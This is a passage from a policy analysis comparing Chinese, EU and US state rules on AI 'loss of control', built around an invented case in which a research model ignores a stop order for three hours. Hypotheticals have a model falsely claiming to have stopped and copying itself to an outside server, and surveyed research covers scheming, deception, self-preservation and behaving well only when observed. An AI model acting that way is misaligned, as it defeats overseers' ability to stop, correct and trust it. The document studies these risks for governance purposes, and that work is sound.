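| Is the event covered? | In guidance, yes; the main binding rules concern public services | Yes, though the company may invoke the Act's exemption for research | As a risk, yes; as a reportable incident, no | As a risk, yes; as a reportable incident, no |
| When does a duty begin? | Under the binding rules, before a public launch | In May, when new training and tools should trigger a lighter test | Before extensive internal use, when the company must review its risk assessment | Before extensive internal use, when the company must review its risk assessment |
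| Who is told? | No authority that the guidance names | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services, if the company has assessed the risk | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, if the company has assessed the risk |
| How soon? | No set deadline | At release, or when the Office asks | In the next summary, normally every three months | In the next summary, normally every three months |
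| Who may order a halt? | No authority clearly has this power over an unreleased model | The company must act if the risk is unacceptable; the Commission's power is in dispute | Only the company | Only the company |

None of the four regimes gives the company a deadline in days, and none clearly lets an official stop the model.

The Chinese column is the hardest to fill in because so many texts overlap. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require registration and a security assessment only for public AI services, so they do not cover a research model that nobody outside the company can use. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services sets out ten incident categories and four severity levels, but it is guidance for service providers, so it also fits an internal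 research model poorly.

The mandatory standard for agents may change this, but in July it was only an approved plan, according to the Chinese industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026). If Chinese regulators knew about the model, they could probably stop it informally, since the company will need their approval for its next product.

The EU's Code works best in May, before anything has gone wrong. A signatory that ran lighter tests after the new training and again after adding the tools would have a good chance of noticing the new ability. But the ignored stop order probably counts only as a near miss, which has no reporting deadline. The ignored order matters even less in California and New York, because nobody was hurt.

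Small changes to the scenario would affect the company's reporting duties more than the capability leap does. If the model had claimed to have stopped while it went on working, the company might have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York, provided the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had copied itself out of secure storage to an outside server, the company would have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days, but might not have to tell the two states until its next summary. If a technician had suffered a minor injury, the company could have to report it to both states but perhaps not to the EU. In each case, the company would report the deception, the copying or the injury, and the model's new research ability would come up only if someone asked how the incident happened.

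The federal AI Kill Switch Act would probably treat the three hours of defiance as an incident in itself, but Congress has not passed it.

### Triggers, harm and evidence

TC260's 2025 sentence describes a path from a leap in intelligence to a contest for control, but does not quantify the harm. California's legislators set a threshold of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, but did not specify how a model might come to evade control. The EU's drafters listed 37 possible sources of risk, from power-seeking to poor supervision, and under the Act a risk counts only if its harm could significantly affect the EU market.

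The frameworks' evidence is thinner than their definitions. California's legislators relied on a state report and their own hearings, and TC260 relied on unnamed industry reports. The EU's drafters left much of the work to the companies, which must test their own models. This is reasonable for a code that has to last several years, but the quality of the evidence then depends on the companies with the most to lose from it. None of these authorities has published a measurement of a leap to support its text. There was little to cite in 2025, but by September 2026 TC260 could have supported its preface with AISI's finding that two new models were well above the earlier trend in hacking.

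Measured against the four steps of the intelligence-explosion argument, the texts differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Step in the argument | TC260's framework | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Adopted in 2026 | Adopted, as a listed source of risk | Left out |
| Each improvement speeds up the next | Adopted in 2026 | Partly adopted: self-improvement is listed, but not its effect on speed | Left out |
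| Capability grows faster than people can test and correct it | Raised as an open question | Partly adopted, through safety margins | Hinted at in the findings, with no duty attached |
| A system with the wrong aims resists control | Adopted, with little on where the aims come from | Adopted, with misalignment named but not explained | Resistance only |

The state laws adopt the smallest part of the researchers' argument but impose some of the firmest duties. A legislator does not have to believe in an intelligence explosion to require a company to prepare for a model that evades control, and this probably made the laws easier to pass.

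### Why a system would have the wrong aims

All the texts are weakest on why an AI system would pursue goals that people did not intend. Researchers usually explain this as a result of training, not hatred or ambition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) recounts a simple experiment with a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to collect it. When the experimenters moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nobody could distinguish this from seeking the coin while the coin stayed in its usual place.

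*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in general terms. A developer believes it has trained an AI to pursue X, but the training reward favoured something slightly different, X′, and the tests do not distinguish the two. In the invented case, the company rewarded the model for better training code, and obeying its operators never conflicted with finishing the work until the engineer interrupted.

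A leap makes such a conflict more likely because a more capable model encounters situations that its training and tests didn't include. It can finish longer projects, so someone is more likely to interrupt one, and it has more ways to continue despite the interruption. This is the main connection between a jump in ability and a loss of control, and none of the frameworks explains it. The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" came closer, but Qing did not explain why an AI's goals would change either.

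TC260's 2026 framework contains most of the researchers' argument, but in three separate places that the committee does not connect. In the preface, TC260 discusses self-acceleration. In a passage on unreliable safety mechanisms, it writes that a model insufficiently aligned during training will not properly internalise safety rules. Elsewhere it describes agents that break rules in pursuit of a legitimate task. The full argument was available to the committee. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, co-wrote the 2024 warning with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, and Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation.

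The omission might not seem to matter, since a law against theft need not explain why people steal. Stix and colleagues add that even if researchers learned to give AI exactly the aims they intended, an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough access and power could still start a disaster. The EU's definition covers both wrong aims and malfunctions because it depends on whether people can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

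The omission affects which countermeasures a company chooses. A company that thinks of control only as having a working off switch will test the switch. If it also worries that it has trained the model to pursue a different goal from the one it intended, it will test the model in situations as unlike its training as possible and interrupt it when it is about to succeed.

### Self-awareness

TC260's 2025 entry on escape from control lists self-awareness first in its title, which Tsinghua CISS translates as "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control". The committee put "self-awareness" in quotation marks in the Chinese title, perhaps out of caution.

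Most researchers' arguments do not require an AI to be self-aware in the sense of being conscious. The AI that ran past the coin presumably had no experience of doing so. The term is much more useful when it means that a model understands what it is, where it is running and whether anyone is testing it. Researchers call this situational awareness, and Barrett and colleagues consider it potentially very dangerous because a model that has it could behave well when observed and badly when not. Testers can also measure it, at least roughly.

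A regulator cannot attach a duty to consciousness because there is no accepted test for it. An official who took the 2025 title literally might wait for signs of consciousness while models were already refusing instructions. Framing the risk this way also makes all of it easier to dismiss. CAICT gave "self-awareness and loss of control" a single medium-to-low priority, although only self-awareness requires a philosophical breakthrough. The *Hongqi Wengao* article that mocked fears of a mysterious "digital life" was likewise criticizing self-awareness, the weaker part of the idea.

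The 2026 edition's entry on unexpected model behaviour is better because it lists things testers can observe and does not mention self-awareness.

### Three ways to grade a loss of control

The official texts use "loss of control" for events as different as an AI research assistant resisting instructions and human extinction. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish these events.

Stix and colleagues, whose three degrees are deviation, bounded and strict loss of control, based them on a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU's and the one in the US Senate bill, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the cost. They gave each a score:

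score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A score of 100 stands for $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. California's threshold of $1 billion in damage scores 61, so the state's definition of catastrophic risk begins at almost the same point where they think loss of control does. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four ended in human extinction.

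None was a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that small, easily contained events should not count as loss of control. They think the EU's Code excludes such events too, because a systemic risk has to affect the EU market. In their view, the three hours of defiance in the invented case would not be a loss of control, though they accept that such events may be "canaries in the coal mine".

Their graph is supposed to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. It therefore cannot show an event that is mild but hard to stop, such as a copy of a model that sits on a foreign server for a year and does nothing. That is one of the most important cases for anyone worried about a later capability leap.

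Barrett and colleagues, of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, ask which part of the control system fails. They use a method from safety-critical industries that divides control into four parts: a controller (such as the company's staff), an actuator (such as the stop command), the controlled process (which includes the AI), and a sensor (such as a monitoring program).

In the invented case, the controller fails first. The staff underestimate the model's capabilities, so their safeguards suit a weaker system. Nobody tests the model in May, so the sensor doesn't reveal the mistake, and finally the AI does not carry out the command. Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers that react too slowly or are unwilling to stop an AI because they depend on it. Both could easily happen in a company whose AI does much of its research. Their framework covers AI in operation but not AI that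 improves itself, so it explains the company's mistakes better than the model.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, grade the general situation instead of one event. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of unintended goals, as in CoinRun
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

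At level 0, nobody has observed any of them. At level 1, they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases of real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm, and at level 5 human corrective measures no longer work. The invented case belongs at level 1 if the company's internal use counts as research and at level 2 if it counts as real use. This ambiguity makes the scale harder for officials to use in judging how worried to be.

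The next table applies all three schemes to the official texts. Most of the placements are a matter of interpretation.

| Text | Degree of loss of control | Part of the control system it mainly concerns | Warning level at which it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's sentence on leaps, 2025 | Strict | The AI | 5 |
| TC260's entry on model behaviour, 2026 | Deviation | The AI | From 1 |
| EU Code | All three if read literally; bounded and strict according to Stix and colleagues | The controller | From 1 |
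| California and New York, planning for catastrophic risk | Bounded and strict | The controller | 4 and 5 |
| California and New York, reports on loss of control | Any degree, once someone is hurt | The sensor | 2 or 4 for a single injury |

China's guidance therefore covers the two ends of the range better than the middle, although TC260 also warns of large cyberattacks by agents, which would be bounded. The American states plan for the middle and top of the range, but they would learn about smaller events mostly when someone is injured.

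The warning levels are the least suited to a sudden capability leap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and most of their levels depend on how often something happens and in how many places. They also mention recursive self-improvement under gradual drift, although it could be abrupt. A model whose capabilities leaped inside one laboratory could take the world from level 1 to level 5 with no widespread incident in between. They do recognise that at high levels the time between detecting a problem and containing it may be too short. They decline to say which level applies today.

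### Are the definitions too vague to enforce?

Many critics think officials are trying to regulate something they cannot define. Stix and colleagues worry about false alarms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI and warns that new safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that AI lacks a common measure of danger like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each of which has required safeguards. Without such a measure, it says, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

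The complaint about the lack of common measures is convincing. Two companies could both comply with the EU's Code yet set their thresholds for loss of control so differently that one would halt a model the other regarded as safe.

The complaint about definitions is weaker. Stix and colleagues also found no agreement on the meaning of "loss of control" in other dangerous industries. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended path or that a remote pilot cannot command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. Regulators do not need one definition for a whole industry because each rule specifies the event it covers, and AI regulators may not need one either.

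The invented case supports this. The company escapes the reporting duty in California because of the words "death or bodily injury", which are clear. In the EU, it avoids a deadline because nobody suffered serious harm. A better definition of control would change neither result. Legislators could close the gap with a narrow rule, such as one requiring companies to report any model that continues to act for more than a minute after a verified stop order. The rule would still not cover the leap itself, but it would lead to a report while the consequences were small.

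Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because nobody has implemented what experts already agree on. Scientists disagree about which abilities lead to loss of control, and officials may have to wait years for an answer, but keeping the stop control out of the model's reach needs no further research.

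Tsinghua CISS suggests another way to make "control" more precise, which is to borrow from the legal rules on when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. In the invented case, the company has overall control of its model because it trained the model, equipped it and set its research programme, but it does not have effective control during the three hours of defiance. A court could use this distinction to hold the company responsible for a model it could not stop. That seems the right result, but the rules were written for people who can be punished, and the analogy may not extend much further.

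The main reply to the critics is that naming a risk early gives officials time to learn about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute ran two crisis exercises that included a loss of control and found a large gap in understanding between policymakers and researchers. An official who first hears the term "loss of control" during an emergency will lose hours finding out what it means. In China, TC260's first framework led to a plan for standards within a few months. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical limits in China's generative AI standard as a sign that regulators would also be willing to set limits on capability.

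This is a good argument for naming the risk in guidance and reporting rules, where a mistake does little harm, but a poor one for vague powers to shut down a company's product, which officials could misuse from the first day. Naming the risk early builds capacity only if someone also funds the work, because a ministry that lists loss of control every September still can't test for it without qualified staff.

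### Responding within hours

Reporting deadlines are too long for reports to serve as an emergency response. Suppose the model in the invented case does a week of a human team's research every hour. It would do 72 weeks of work within New York's 72-hour deadline and 360 weeks, or almost seven years, within California's 15-day deadline. The reports help officials investigate and warn others, but someone has to stop the model long before a report is due.

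Barrett and colleagues point out that if an AI acts much faster than its controller, the controller has to act on predictions instead of waiting for feedback, which in practice means deciding on the response in advance. Stix and colleagues want broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and strict limits on what each system may access. They think society may have to live permanently with AI that could cause a disaster if something triggered it, so a plan has to work more than once.

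China already has much of the legal and planning framework for AI emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs of them, rescuing people when they happen, and rebuilding afterwards. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI in April 2025, more than a year before his Shanghai speech.

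Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies for the first two phases. In these policies, developers state beforehand what they will test, which results would count as dangerous and how they will respond. They want Chinese regulators to require these policies along with tests for catastrophic risks. China already has a voluntary framework of this kind, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release.

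A commitment made in advance is valuable after a leap because nobody has to argue about what to do while the model is running. But Zhang and colleagues expect tests "at set intervals" to provide a "real-time indicator" of catastrophic risk, which periodic tests cannot do. In the invented case, the model could pass from below the yellow line to above the red one between March and September. The policy would work only if changes such as new tools also triggered tests, as they do under the EU's Code. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes, not fire escapes. A country needs both, but response and rescue remain much less developed than prevention.

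The American framework would put independent examiners inside the companies, as bank and nuclear regulators do. Within six months, government agencies would also publish hazard levels that cover loss of control, after testing them against real incidents. Resident examiners would help more in the invented case than any of the existing rules, because one of them might ask about the computing bill before the engineer did. They would be even more useful if they had authority to pause a model for a day or two. A short pause does a company little harm if the alarm is false, so officials could use it on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would require.

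Once the model has stopped, other developers need to know what happened, because if a particular tool or training method caused the leap, a competitor may be about to use it. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies could pass incident notices to users and security companies. Microsoft wants governments to prepare for severe incidents that cross borders, and Thorbecke calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information.

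Such a channel would be easier to agree on than a treaty on capabilities, because a warning can leave out the most valuable secrets. The developer in the invented case could report that a model with a certain kind of tool had ignored a stop order and that cancelling its passwords had worked. A competitor in another country could then check its own models the same day without learning how the developer trained its model.
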